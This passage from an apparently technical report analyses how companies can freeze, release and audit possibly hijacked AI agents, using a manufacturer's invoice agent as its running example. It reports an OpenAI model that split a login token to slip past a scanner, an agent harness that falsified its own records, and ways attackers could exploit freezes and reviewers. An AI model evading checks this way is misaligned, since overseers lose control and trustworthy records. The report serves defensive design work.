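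Suppose agent A delegates authority to B, which passes it to C. Under the draft, if A loses that authority, B and C lose it too, but they keep any permissions they received independently. Without this rule, a hijacker who expected to lose an agent could first hand its authority to a helper.

The same rule makes a false accusation more damaging. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent delegates to three agents, and each of those delegates to three more, an attacker who frames only the purchasing agent could stop 13 agents, including itself. The draft also includes a kill switch that can stop every agent working on behalf of a particular person. AEGIS acknowledges that someone who gained control of the kill switch could deny service to legitimate agents, and recommends stricter authorisation for using it.

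Mistakes would be hard to correct, because the draft never allows a revoked identity or permission to return. After a false alarm, the company would have to issue new permissions to the purchasing agent and to everything below it. AEGIS argues that this ensures every period of authority has a fresh authorisation behind it. That is a good reason for permanent revocation after a real compromise, but for an automatic first response it would be better to suspend the delegated permissions and revoke them only if the review confirms the threat.

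The draft's timing rules also conflict. A revocation must block any action that has not yet taken effect, but the kill switch may take up to 60 seconds to reach every enforcement point. In the meantime, one point may allow an action that another blocks.

When an agent works for two others and one of them is frozen, stopping the shared agent interrupts legitimate work, but leaving it running may let it finish jobs for the frozen one. Zhu and Wang let the shared agent continue only after it explicitly switches to authority that is sufficient without the frozen agent's. In their test, the system rejected a job that needed authority from both of the other agents but presented it from only one.

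The manufacturer could similarly give the invoice agent its own permission to pay known suppliers, so that routine payments continue when the purchasing agent is frozen. The gateway should still hold any task that came from the purchasing agent. Otherwise, the invoice agent might use its valid permissions to carry out a hijacker's instructions.

### Pausing monitors and reversal scripts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor that pauses a session and lets the user decide whether to continue. OpenAI built it after problems with an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran, so that the scanner never encountered the whole token.

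A check on single actions can miss signs that the model is getting around a restriction, so the monitor examines the whole sequence of actions. If it finds such signs, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user inspects the session and can resume it if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The test could not show how often the monitor stops legitimate work, because it included only situations where the model had misbehaved. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, but it describes the monitor's first version as deliberately conservative and has continued tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

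A false pause does little harm when a user who understands the task is there to lift it. If nobody is watching the invoice agent overnight, a false pause could last until morning. But a user who is there also wants the task finished, and may too readily accept a hijacked agent's explanation of what it was doing.

In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) propose a different safeguard for a system that responds to intruders in company networks. When it acts alone, the system may take only reversible measures, such as ending a login session or quarantining an email. Deleting data or destroying a credential requires a person's approval. For every measure it proposes, the system must write a script that lets an analyst reverse the measure with one click. Before acting, it tries the measure on a simulated copy of the network to check, for example, that it would not cut off the only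 server that looks up internet addresses.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no tests of the reversal scripts or the simulation. The part of the system they trained could choose only among four kinds of enquiry and a final verdict, so it took no containment measures that a script could have reversed. Their published tests, from September 2026, cover other parts of the system. On eight days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that the system had not seen in training, 91 per cent of its accusations were correct and it found 87 per cent of the hostile events. The median time from the first sign of trouble to a recommendation was 6.3 seconds, but the breakdown of that time includes no simulated trial.

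The design is also unclear about who approves reversible measures. One passage requires a person to approve any change to infrastructure, while another lets reversible measures run automatically once a second AI component has checked the reasoning. Administrators can return the whole system to basic logging within a minute. This would help during a wave of false alarms, but an intruder with an administrator's account could use it to turn off automated containment.

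Reversal scripts can go out of date too. If someone removes one of the invoice agent's permissions for good reason during the review, a script that restores the agent's permissions from before the freeze would restore that one as well.

### How long to hold an agent without a review

A false freeze can last indefinitely if nobody reviews it. A freeze lease prevents this by ending the freeze after a set time unless someone renews it. *Why Automated Response Needs a Safety Harness* (Archer, 2026), a short post for the security company Abnormal, recommends a time limit for every access policy that software applies automatically, and automatic reversal if false alarms surge. The post includes no test results. Automatic reversal is risky because an attacker could provoke false alarms until the software lifted a justified restriction.

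Releasing an agent without a review is a gamble, and the company can calculate when it is worth taking. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *d* the damage if the company releases a compromised agent unreviewed, *c* the cost per minute of freezing an innocent one, and *T* the average time until a review finishes. Immediate release has an expected cost of *pd*. Holding the agent until the review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*cT*. Holding is therefore better when

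*pd* > (1 − *p*)*cT*.

Suppose *p* is 0.09, as it was for alarms from the hosting company's detector alone, *T* is 30 minutes and *d* is $100,000. The table also shows a 30-minute lease, assuming that review times follow an exponential distribution, so that about 37 per cent of reviews take longer than the lease.

| Cost of freezing an innocent agent | Release at once | 30-minute lease | Hold until review |
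|---|---|---|---|
| $200 a minute | $9,000 | $6,762 | $5,460 |
| $1,000 a minute | $9,000 | $20,568 | $27,300 |

The company should hold the agent at $200 a minute and release it at $1,000. The two choices cost the same at about $330 a minute. The lease is never the cheapest option, whatever its length. With an exponential distribution, the expected remaining wait is always 30 minutes, however long the agent has been frozen, so if holding is the better choice at the start, it stays better as the freeze continues.

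A lease becomes useful when a long wait suggests that no review is coming. Suppose one alarm in ten gets lost and is never reviewed. At $200 a minute, holding the agent for another minute costs 0.91 × $200 = $182 on average, while releasing it costs $9,000. Holding is worthwhile only while the chance that the review finishes in the next minute is above 182 / 9,000, or about 2 per cent. That chance starts at 3 per cent and falls as it becomes more likely that the alarm has been lost. It reaches 2 per cent after about 53 minutes, so that is the best length for the lease.

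These results assume that reviewers always reach the right verdict, that *p* stays the same during the wait and that every minute of a freeze costs the same. They also assume that a hijacker does the full damage after release and that freezing a compromised agent costs nothing. An attacker can undermine some of these assumptions. He can flood the analyst with alarms to delay the review until the lease on his hijacked agent runs out. If a freeze costs $200 a minute on an ordinary day and $1,000 at the end of the quarter, he also has a reason to act then, when the formula favours release.

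When the lease ends, the gateway could release the agent only partly, letting it pay known suppliers but still refusing payments to new accounts. Suppose this restriction, like the hold on new accounts in the earlier example, prevents 90 per cent of the damage and costs $100 if the agent is innocent. The expected cost is then 0.09 × $10,000 + 0.91 × $100 = $991, much less than that of either a full freeze or a full release. A full freeze makes more sense when a hijacker could do most of the damage despite the restriction, for example by changing known suppliers' bank details.

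### What a release cannot restore

A released agent can pay an overdue invoice, but it cannot recover an expired discount or a delivery the supplier has given to another customer. *c* should include these losses, even though they occur suddenly rather than at a steady rate per minute. For example, a ten-minute freeze may cost nothing at noon but a great deal just before the bank's daily cut-off.

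Half-finished work can be harder to repair. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 supplier records to a new system, and a freeze stops it after 6,000. Some programs use the new records and others the old ones, and staff keep making changes in both systems. If the agent continues with record 6,001 after its release, it will miss the changes staff made to the old copies of the first 6,000. SoundGate does not solve this problem, because it does not undo the earlier steps of a longer operation.

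The company can limit the damage by moving the records in small batches and having a separate program finish or undo the current batch when a freeze begins. The agent should not control this program, since a hijacker could otherwise use the clean-up to keep working.

### Repeated freezes

An attacker may be able to freeze the agent again after each release. If a review takes 30 minutes and he needs 10 minutes to trigger the next alarm, the agent works only a quarter of the time, even if every review correctly clears it. If the rigged invoice is still in the queue, he may not have to do anything more, because the agent will read it again after its release and set off the same alarm.

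The reviewer should therefore remove the invoice from the queue and the agent's memory, and record which evidence the review explained. If the same evidence arrives again from the same source, the gateway can hold payments to the supplier concerned and let the agent continue its other work. As with cool-down periods, though, a hijacker could exploit any protection from freezes that the agent gets after a false alarm, so new evidence from the bank should still be enough to freeze the agent.

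### Releases obtained by fraud

A hijacker whose agent is frozen will want someone to release it. He might tell the analyst that two suppliers have merged, which was the true cause of the invoice agent's first false alarm. He might also steal her account or plant an innocent explanation in the notes she reads during the review. A well-built gate does not prevent any of this. Khan explicitly leaves it to the company using SoundGate to ensure that a recorded approval came from the operator.

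The analyst should check explanations through a channel the attacker does not control. She could phone the supplier at the number in the company's own records, not the one in the email about the merger. She should also give more weight to the gateway and bank logs than to the agent's account of events.

A release order needs the same authentication as a freeze order. It should name the freeze it ends, so that nobody can reuse an earlier genuine order to end a later freeze. Requiring a second person's approval would make fraud harder, and a signed record would help investigators trace it.

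The manufacturer can also restore permissions in stages. The agent might at first only read and sort invoices, then make small payments to known suppliers, and regain its other permissions the next day. A patient hijacker could behave well during the early stages, but the company would have more time to discover the fraud before he could move large sums.

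## Two-person confirmation and the cost of waiting

If a single analyst can release a frozen agent, a hijacker has to deceive only that analyst. Two-person confirmation requires two separately authenticated people to approve an action before it takes effect. This makes fraudulent releases and forged freezes harder, but it adds a delay.

### What a second approver can catch

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls two-person confirmation "dual authorization" and presents it as protection against insiders. Each organisation decides which commands need it. A second approver also helps when the first has made a mistake, believed a false story or lost control of an account. If the manufacturer's analyst believes a hijacker's story about merged suppliers, a colleague may still recognise that it is false.

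The two approvals have to be separate in practice. If one administrator can reset both approvers' passwords, anyone who takes over that administrator's account can give both approvals.

The US Air Force has long used a strict version of this control for nuclear weapons. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorised people to be present for any task in a "no-lone zone". Both must know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, and step in to stop it. A team may not consist of two people with only interim certification, or of an entry guard and someone inside the zone. Units must report a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no tampering occurred.

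By this standard, a manager who signs whatever the security team sends her would not count as a second approver. The manufacturer needs someone who knows what the invoice agent normally does and can read the bank's log. It should also avoid pairing two new employees.

Two dishonest approvers can defeat the control together. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state government standard, assumes that malicious collusion is much less likely than one person acting alone. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. If two of the manufacturer's six approvers are working together and can pick each other's requests, they always succeed, whereas software that picks two approvers at random for each request would pick that pair once in 15 times on average.

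### The arithmetic of approval

Let *s* be the probability that an approver approves an unjustified freeze, and *m* the probability that an approver withholds approval from a justified one. Assume for now that approvers make mistakes independently.

Assume that each person independently approves an unjustified freeze with probability *s* and withholds approval from a justified one with probability *m*. If two people must both approve, a wrongful freeze requires both to make a mistake, which has probability *s*². A justified freeze fails if either withholds approval, which has probability 1 − (1 − *m*)². If one approval out of two is enough, the probability of a wrongful freeze is 1 − (1 − *s*)² and that of a missed one is *m*². If two of three people must approve, the probability of a wrongful freeze is 3*s*²(1 − *s*) + *s*³, and the same formula with *m* gives the probability of a missed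 one.

The table uses *s* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.10. The last column assumes that everyone approves and that response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 minutes.

| Who must approve | Wrongful freeze | Missed freeze | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 10% | 10 min |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 1% | 5 min |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 19% | 15 min |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 2.8% | 8 min 20 s |

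Requiring both approvals makes wrongful freezes 20 times rarer but nearly doubles the share of justified freezes that fail. Requiring two approvals out of three does better than relying on one person on every measure, though it interrupts three people for each request. These gains depend on the approvers making mistakes independently, as with the voting among agents described earlier.

### When approvers make the same mistake

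Two analysts who read the same forged log entry may both believe it. If *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the probability that both wrongly approve is *s*² + *ρs*(1 − *s*). A correlation of 0.5 raises wrongful freezes under the both-of-two rule from 0.25 to 2.6 per cent. With a correlation of 1, wrongful freezes reach 5 per cent and missed freezes fall to 10 per cent, the same as for one person, so the second approver adds only delay.

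The correlation also depends on who causes the mistake. Two tired analysts rarely both misread the same log, so a company that studies its past errors may find little correlation. But an attacker who plants evidence where both will read it can push the correlation close to 1, so the approvers should check different records. For example, one could read the gateway's log while the other asks the bank what the agent tried to pay.

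People may also put less effort into a check when they know someone else is doing it too. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this in two laboratory experiments in which participants searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists search mammograms. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner checking after the other.

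Second inspectors who could not see the first inspectors' marks showed no sign of making less effort than people working alone. Those who could see the marks searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors, but they also raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than single inspectors.

Cymek reviews earlier studies with less encouraging results. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In another study, people checking a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it. A junior analyst might similarly approve a request with little scrutiny if a respected colleague has already approved it.

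The experiments give some reason to think that hiding the first approver's decision until the second has recorded their own would help, although none of the participants were reviewing security alarms. Hiding it also takes little effort.

Approvers can also come to rely on the detector. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research finding that both experts and novices monitor automated systems less carefully than they should, particularly when those systems are very reliable. A more reliable detector may therefore make approvers less likely to notice a forged alarm.

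Airports face a similar problem, because luggage screeners rarely see a real weapon. Cymek describes how airports insert images of fake threats into X-ray scans to improve detection. The manufacturer could occasionally send its approvers a practice request that they should refuse. The gateway would have to be unable to carry out these requests, in case someone approves one.

### Human review and automatic containment in one simulation

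Software can act much faster than any approver. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to leave its boundary. A fast stop is useful only if the software picks the right targets. Canale used the simulated company described earlier to test whether it does.

The simulation ran for two days and included 73 attacks, along with legitimate surprises such as a service launch and a reorganisation. Canale compared three ways of handling the alarms:

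- Under human review, a person examined every alarm, after a delay drawn from a distribution based on working hours.
- Under automatic containment, a language model judged each alarm. If it called the activity malicious with at least 80 per cent confidence, software isolated the account or machine at once. If it called the activity benign, software closed the alarm. Everything else went to a person.
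- The strict version of automatic containment required 95 per cent confidence before isolating anything.

| | Human review | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 min | 8.9 min |
| Alarms a person reviewed, per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment took 16 actions a day, 2 of which hit legitimate activity, such as an engineer responding to an incident. With the stricter threshold, it took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrongful. The scored period lasted a day and a half, so the stricter threshold prevented about one wrongful action in total.

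Neither approach contained most of the 73 attacks. The detectors raised alarms on only 39, so the other 34 never reached a person or the model. Automation did worse mainly because the model could also close alarms. Depending on the model, it dismissed alarms for 12 or 17 of the 39 detected attacks, as described earlier, which would leave 27 or 22 to contain. The paper does not explain why automatic containment stopped only 17, or why human review stopped 32 rather than all 39.

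The speed comparison is also uncertain because the two medians cover different sets of attacks, and the 17 that automation contained may have been easier to recognise. The simulation gave human reviewers a delay but apparently no error rate, so it does not measure how often a person would be fooled. It also had about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people, far more than a real company would face. With fewer real attacks, a larger share of automatic actions would probably hit innocent targets.

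A combination that Canale did not test might do better than either approach. Software could isolate a target when the model rates an attack as highly likely, while a person still reviewed every alarm the model classified as benign. The company would still isolate targets quickly, and the model could not dismiss a real attack without human review, but analysts would save much less time.

### An approval request at 6:36 in the morning

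*How Darktrace Could Have Stopped a Surprise DDoS Incident* (Sosa, 2022) describes a malware download that happened while a proposed block was waiting for approval. Darktrace sells automatic response software, and one customer had set it to ask for approval before acting. On 15 August 2022, at 6:36 a.m., the software proposed blocking all outgoing connections from a suspicious machine for an hour. Nobody approved the block, probably because nobody was at work. At 6:59 the machine downloaded XorDDoS, malware that uses infected machines to flood other systems with traffic. The customer quarantined the machine by hand at 8:54.

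Sosa writes that an automatic block would have prevented the attack entirely. It would have stopped the 6:59 download but ended at 7:36, 78 minutes before the customer acted. The intruder, who had probably been able to log in to the machine since midnight, could then have tried again. Darktrace might have responded to a second attempt with another block, but the account does not establish that. The attack also seems to have done limited harm, because the customer's firewall blocked the malware's attempts to contact its operators.

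Darktrace has a commercial interest in the lesson it draws, and a single missed attack cannot show how many healthy machines the automatic mode would have blocked. The timeline is still good evidence that a response requiring approval may not happen at all outside working hours. Sosa also cites an analysis by the security company Mandiant that found more than half of ransomware compromises occur outside those hours.

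### Who may freeze and who may release

The right number of approvers depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would cause. The table below compares two decisions, using the error rates and response times given above. It also includes the extra wait when one approver refuses and another has to answer.

The first decision is whether to freeze the invoice agent after an alarm that has a 9 per cent chance of being real. As before, a wrongful freeze costs $2,000, and a hijacker takes $3,000 a minute while the approvers decide, or $198,000 in total if they never freeze it. The second decision is whether to freeze 40 such agents when there is a 5 per cent chance that an intruder controls one of them.

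| Who must approve | Expected cost, invoice agent | Expected cost, all 40 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; software freezes at once | $1,820 | $79,900 |
| Either of two | $1,940 | $12,250 |
| Two of three | $3,140 | $6,080 |
| One person | $4,300 | $9,650 |
| Both of two | $6,670 | $7,050 |
| No freeze at all | $17,820 | $9,900 |

When only the invoice agent is frozen, freezing first and asking afterwards costs the least, and requiring two approvals is the most expensive way to freeze it. When all 40 agents are frozen together, an immediate freeze is by far the worst choice, and requiring approval from two of three approvers is the best. Requiring only one approval is hardly better than doing nothing, because the occasional wrongful freeze of all 40 agents is so expensive.

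This supports an asymmetric design, in which one authenticated source can impose a short, narrow freeze but more drastic actions need two people:

| Action | Who may order it | While the decision is pending |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one agent for up to an hour | Software that follows a response rule, or one analyst | The freeze takes effect at once |
| Freeze a large group of agents | Two people | Software holds payments to new accounts |
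| Revoke an agent's credentials | Two people | The agent stays frozen |
| Release an agent that can only read and sort | One person | The agent stays frozen |
| Release an agent that can move money | Two people, neither of whom asked for the release | The agent stays frozen |

Software can still replace a single key if the bank confirms that the key has leaked. Revoking all of an agent's credentials is more serious, because other agents may depend on them. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed design for controlling company agents, similarly lets agents carry out low-risk, reversible operations on their own, but a company can require a person's approval for irreversible ones, such as permanently blocking a bank account.

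Requiring a second person to approve a release is not always worth the delay. Suppose freezing an innocent agent costs $200 a minute and releasing a compromised one would do $100,000 of damage. Waiting for the second approver takes five more minutes, which costs another $1,000 if the agent is innocent. If each approver has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving the release of a compromised agent, the second is worth having only when the agent is more than 17 per cent likely to be compromised. If a hijacker has a story that would deceive each approver half the time, the threshold drops to about 4 per cent. (Both figures ignore justified releases that an approver wrongly refuses.) The second approver therefore protects mainly against deliberate fraud, and the company can do without one for agents that could do little damage.

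A forger who controls the single authenticated source can still freeze the invoice agent. The design limits this to one agent and about an hour, but he can try again, so a person should step in when the same agent is frozen repeatedly.

### Emergencies at night

Suppose an intruder takes over the invoice agent at 2 a.m. and nobody answers the alarm until 4:18, the same delay as between Darktrace's proposal and the customer's quarantine. Under the asymmetric design, software freezes the agent as soon as the evidence meets the response rule. The one-hour freeze lease runs out at about 3 a.m. If it ends in a partial release, as recommended earlier, the agent can pay known suppliers but no new accounts for the remaining 78 minutes.

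The design works less well against an intruder who controls many agents at night, because a wide freeze needs two people. The manufacturer can hold payments to new accounts in the meantime, but agents that run industrial equipment may have no equally safe restriction. A company with such agents should keep two people on duty overnight. It could also let software freeze the whole group on evidence that outsiders can rarely forge, such as failed attestations from several agents.

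A false freeze can be an emergency too. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order blood, and a false alarm freezes the agent when only one approver is awake. A rule that always required two people to lift a freeze could then endanger a patient.

NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. The previous version of the control, which the security company Tenable reproduces in *AC 3(2)*, said that organisations do not require dual authorisation in such cases. The newer wording leaves more to judgement, which seems right for automated freezes because the urgent step could be either stopping an agent or releasing it.

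A separate NIST control describes an audited override of automated access controls. The organisation decides in advance which roles may use it and under what conditions, such as a threat to human life or to a critical business function. The U.S. Air Force likewise allows deviations from the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people or to the security of a weapon. War exercises do not count as emergencies, and team members must report every deviation immediately.

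An attacker may invent an emergency, for example by telling the lone analyst that a supplier will stop deliveries unless the invoice agent pays tonight. The override should therefore restore only the function that the emergency requires. At the manufacturer, the analyst could use it to make one payment to an account already on the supplier list, but not to release the agent. At the hospital, it could allow orders for blood from the usual store for two hours. Using the override should also alert a second person immediately, even if that person cannot respond until morning.

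A person should review each override, since a plausible explanation may satisfy a language model. In one of Canale's tests, an attacker used emergency access when there was no incident and described the work as routine maintenance. Gemini 4 closed the case on the first attempt.

### When an approver does not answer

In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, an approval request that times out either ends the operation or puts it on hold, depending on the company's settings. The manufacturer needs a separate default for each action. If nobody answers a request to revoke credentials or release the agent, the agent stays frozen until the lease ends. If nobody answers a request to freeze all 40 agents, the hold on new accounts continues and the request goes to the next people on the list.

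A larger pool of approvers makes it less likely that too few will respond. If each person is reachable 90 per cent of the time, two named approvers are both reachable 81 per cent of the time. In a pool of three, at least two people are reachable 97.2 per cent of the time, and in a pool of four, 99.6 per cent.

The drawback is that an attacker can try to deceive more people and steal more accounts. With *s* = 0.05, the probability of a wrongful freeze is 1.4 per cent if any two of four people can approve it, compared with 0.25 per cent if two named people must. The company can avoid most of this increase by asking two people first and turning to the others only if one of them does not answer. If someone refuses, the request should not go to anyone else, because an attacker could then keep asking until two people agreed.

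A company with only one analyst can't use two-person confirmation within its security team. The Missouri Office of Administration requires compensating controls, such as more auditing, when one person performs every role. The manufacturer could also train someone in its finance department to be the second confirmer, who would know the suppliers better than a second security analyst.

### Attackers who flood the reviewers

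The 76 daily reviews in Canale's simulation would take one person more than six hours at five minutes each. Requiring a second approver for every alarm would double the staff time. Anyone able to trigger alarms could then take up most of both people's working day, much as altered sensor readings in the ConfGuard experiment caused nearly every decision to go to a planner.

With the asymmetric design, a flood of alarms delays releases but not the first freeze of an agent, which needs no approval. An attacker could use this to keep legitimate agents frozen. He could freeze the invoice agent, for example, and then provoke alarms about other agents to keep the approvers busy. Release requests for agents that are expensive to stop should therefore have their own queue, with at least one person assigned to it.

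A flood of requests can also wear approvers down until they approve without reading. Even without fatigue, repetition helps a hijacker who wants his agent released. If each request has an independent 5 per cent chance of deceiving one approver, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64 per cent. If two independent approvers must both agree, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Fatigue would raise both figures, and it would probably affect both approvers at once.

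The manufacturer can allow only one open request per agent and require new evidence before anyone repeats a refused request. The repeat should go to the same approver, who will remember why they refused the first one.

The time each approval takes is also worth monitoring. Canale's simulated attacks include an insider who gets approval from several people within seconds, which is too fast for anyone to have read the evidence. If two people approve the invoice agent's release that quickly, the gateway should keep the agent frozen and send the request to a third person for review.

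## Receipts that show who froze what, and why

Signed, tamper-evident receipts record who approved a release and when. Without this record, a company can't notice that two people approved a release within seconds. The receipts also let the company find a wrongful freeze, reverse it and trace it to whoever caused it.

### A receipt for the invoice agent

Suppose the manufacturer's software freezes the invoice agent on 30 September, when quarter-end traffic and two merged suppliers make it look hijacked. Once the freeze takes effect, the gateway writes this receipt:

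| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4,182 | Whether any receipts are missing |
| Target | The invoice agent | Whether the evidence concerned this agent |
| Requester | The security tool | Whether it had authority over the agent |
| Approvers | None; the rules let software freeze one agent for an hour | Whether anyone skipped a required approval |
| Evidence digest | Hash of a file with the gateway's and the bank's logs, 13:40 to 14:01 | Whether someone changed the evidence later |
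| Rule version | "Unusual call rate with refused payments", version 14 | Whether the rule in force allowed a freeze |
| Response and scope | Freeze; every action by this agent, no other agents | Whether the freeze was too broad |
| Time | Ordered at 14:02:10, in effect at 14:02:12 | How long the agent could still act |
| Expiry | 15:02:12 | Whether the freeze outlasted its lease |
| Outcome | Refused the agent's next request; two payments already at the bank | Whether the stop worked, and what needs following up |
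| Previous hash | Hash of receipt 4,181 | Whether someone altered the history |
| Signature | Made with the gateway's key | Which component wrote the receipt |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the hash. A receipt that includes the hash of the evidence file lets a reviewer check later that the company hasn't altered the evidence, without showing suppliers' bank details to everyone who reads the log. The company has to keep the file for as long as anyone may appeal, because a reviewer can't check the hash without it.

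At 14:58 two people release the agent. The gateway writes a new receipt that identifies the freeze and records both approvers, their reason, and that the freeze was a mistake. The original freeze receipt, 4,182, stays unchanged. Detectors that use an agent's history must read both receipts, or the mistaken freeze will count against the agent next time.

Several engineers published draft formats for such records in 2026. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a receipt that records who made a decision, which tool it concerned, the result and the time. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) ties receipt fields to the EU's AI Act and its rules on digital resilience in finance. The drafts overlap a good deal. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) lists several of them and states that signing records and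 linking each to the one before is not new. The drafts mostly cover an agent's own actions and requests for access, so a company would have to add fields such as the expiry of a freeze.

### Orders that fail or never come

A log of successful freezes reveals nothing about suppressed ones. Mih (2026), in *Agent Action Capsules*, requires a record for every refusal, block, error and timeout, arguing that a trail of successes alone "cannot prove its gates ever fired". For automated freezes, the log also needs an entry when nothing happens after an alarm:

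| Event that needs a receipt | What would otherwise stay hidden |
|---|---|
| The gateway refuses a freeze order | Someone's attempt to stop a legitimate agent |
| The gateway accepts an order but cannot carry it out | A hijacked agent that staff believe is frozen |
| An approver refuses a release | A hijacker looking for an easier approver |
| An alarm ends without an order | A justified freeze that someone prevented or forgot |
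| A freeze expires without a review | An attacker waiting for the lease to run out |

In September 2026, OpenAI's staff were unsure whether a run should have stopped. A record showing that an alarm had not led to an order would have helped them.

Refusals should carry a reason. Erik P's *Response to Consultation*, a practitioner's submission to the Financial Stability Board, gives the example of an assistant that reads a malicious document and attempts a wire transfer. The enforcement point refuses the transfer because it needs a person's confirmation, and signs a denial receipt with a reason code. Investigators can then reconstruct the attempted hijacking even though no money moved.

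If the log records every refused order, an attacker can fill it with junk. Public certificate logs face the same problem, so they accept only submissions that trace back to an approved authority. The manufacturer could write a full receipt for any order signed with a known key and record the rest only as a count, such as "312 unsigned orders between 14:00 and 14:01".

### How a log reveals tampering

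Each receipt includes the hash of the one before it, which forms a hash chain. If *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint of receipt *n* is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, contents of receipt *n*).

Each receipt stores the fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone changes the requester in receipt 4,182, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in receipt 4,183. To hide the change, they have to rewrite every later receipt too. An intruder with the signing keys can do that, or delete the most recent receipts, and the result will pass every check. The company therefore has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone beyond the intruder's reach.

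Checking an old receipt against the latest fingerprint requires every receipt in between. A Merkle tree greatly reduces this work. The log hashes each receipt, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one "root" hash is left. With eight receipts, someone who holds the fourth needs only three other hashes to recompute the root: the hash of the third receipt, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. If the result matches the root the log has signed, the fourth receipt is in the log.

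Doubling the number of receipts adds one hash to the proof, so a log of *N* receipts needs about log₂ *N* hashes. For a million receipts, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. A similar proof, of at most 21 hashes, shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's receipts in the same order.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates, uses such trees. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs let a website's owner discover a bad certificate but do not prevent one from being issued. Receipts would likewise let an agent's owner discover a bad freeze but would not prevent it.

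A dishonest log operator can still keep two histories. The operator could show the invoice agent's owner that an analyst ordered the freeze, and show the auditor that no freeze occurred. Each version would have a valid tree and a valid signature. The owner and the auditor can detect the fraud only by comparing signed roots. If their roots differ for the same number of receipts, they can prove that the operator gave them different histories.

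Laurie and colleagues call this comparison "gossip" and leave its design to others. They write that until a mechanism for it exists, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. A company can arrange a simple version by sending every signed root to outside witnesses, such as its bank and its auditor. A root reveals nothing about the receipts beneath it. If the witnesses get a root every ten minutes and someone compares the roots, an intruder can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of receipts without being detected.

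The IETF has since generalised the idea in its work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) describes a service that accepts signed statements, adds them to a log and returns a proof that anyone can check offline. The standard concerns software supply chains, but *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts it to agents' actions. An issuer can register the same statement with several services, so the manufacturer does not have to depend on a single log.

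### What a valid receipt leaves open

Birkholz and colleagues warn that registering a statement proves only who produced it. Receipt 4,182 shows that the security tool ordered a freeze based on certain logs. If an outsider planted an entry in those logs, the digest preserves the forged entry. This is still useful because investigators can examine exactly what misled the detector.

Issuers can also withhold statements, and signing cannot reveal an entry that a component never wrote. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent harness a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record as it ran. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, and the chain verified all 28 times. In all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, the harness was the only writer of the record.

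Omissions also happen without an attacker. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls the model had made out of its records. It had rejected the replies containing those calls and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Careful reading misses many altered records. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place. Of three AI examiners, the one best at telling altered records from clean ones flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent respectively.

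A second record, which the test environment kept outside the harness, did work. Comparing the two records in both directions caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers had set their rules before those records existed, which makes the result more convincing. But nobody in the test attacked the second record, and an intruder who controls both writers can make the records agree.

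Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no sound rule can confirm that every action complied if the party under audit can leave out an action without changing the independent records. The auditor would see the same evidence whether or not a violation occurred. A single well-documented violation can still disprove the claim of full compliance. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose signed email log passes verification and lists three messages, while the mail gateway shows four.

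The right second writer for freezes depends on which problem the company wants to detect. The bank's log is good for detecting a failed freeze, because it would show payments after 14:02:12. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts that the receiving service attests, which would make such a log easier to trust. But the bank cannot tell a wrongly frozen agent from one with nothing to pay. An unrecorded freeze is more likely to show up in the harness's log, as a run of refused requests with no matching receipt. A hijacked harness could invent those refusals, so the company would need to investigate before treating them as proof of a freeze.

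### When the log is down

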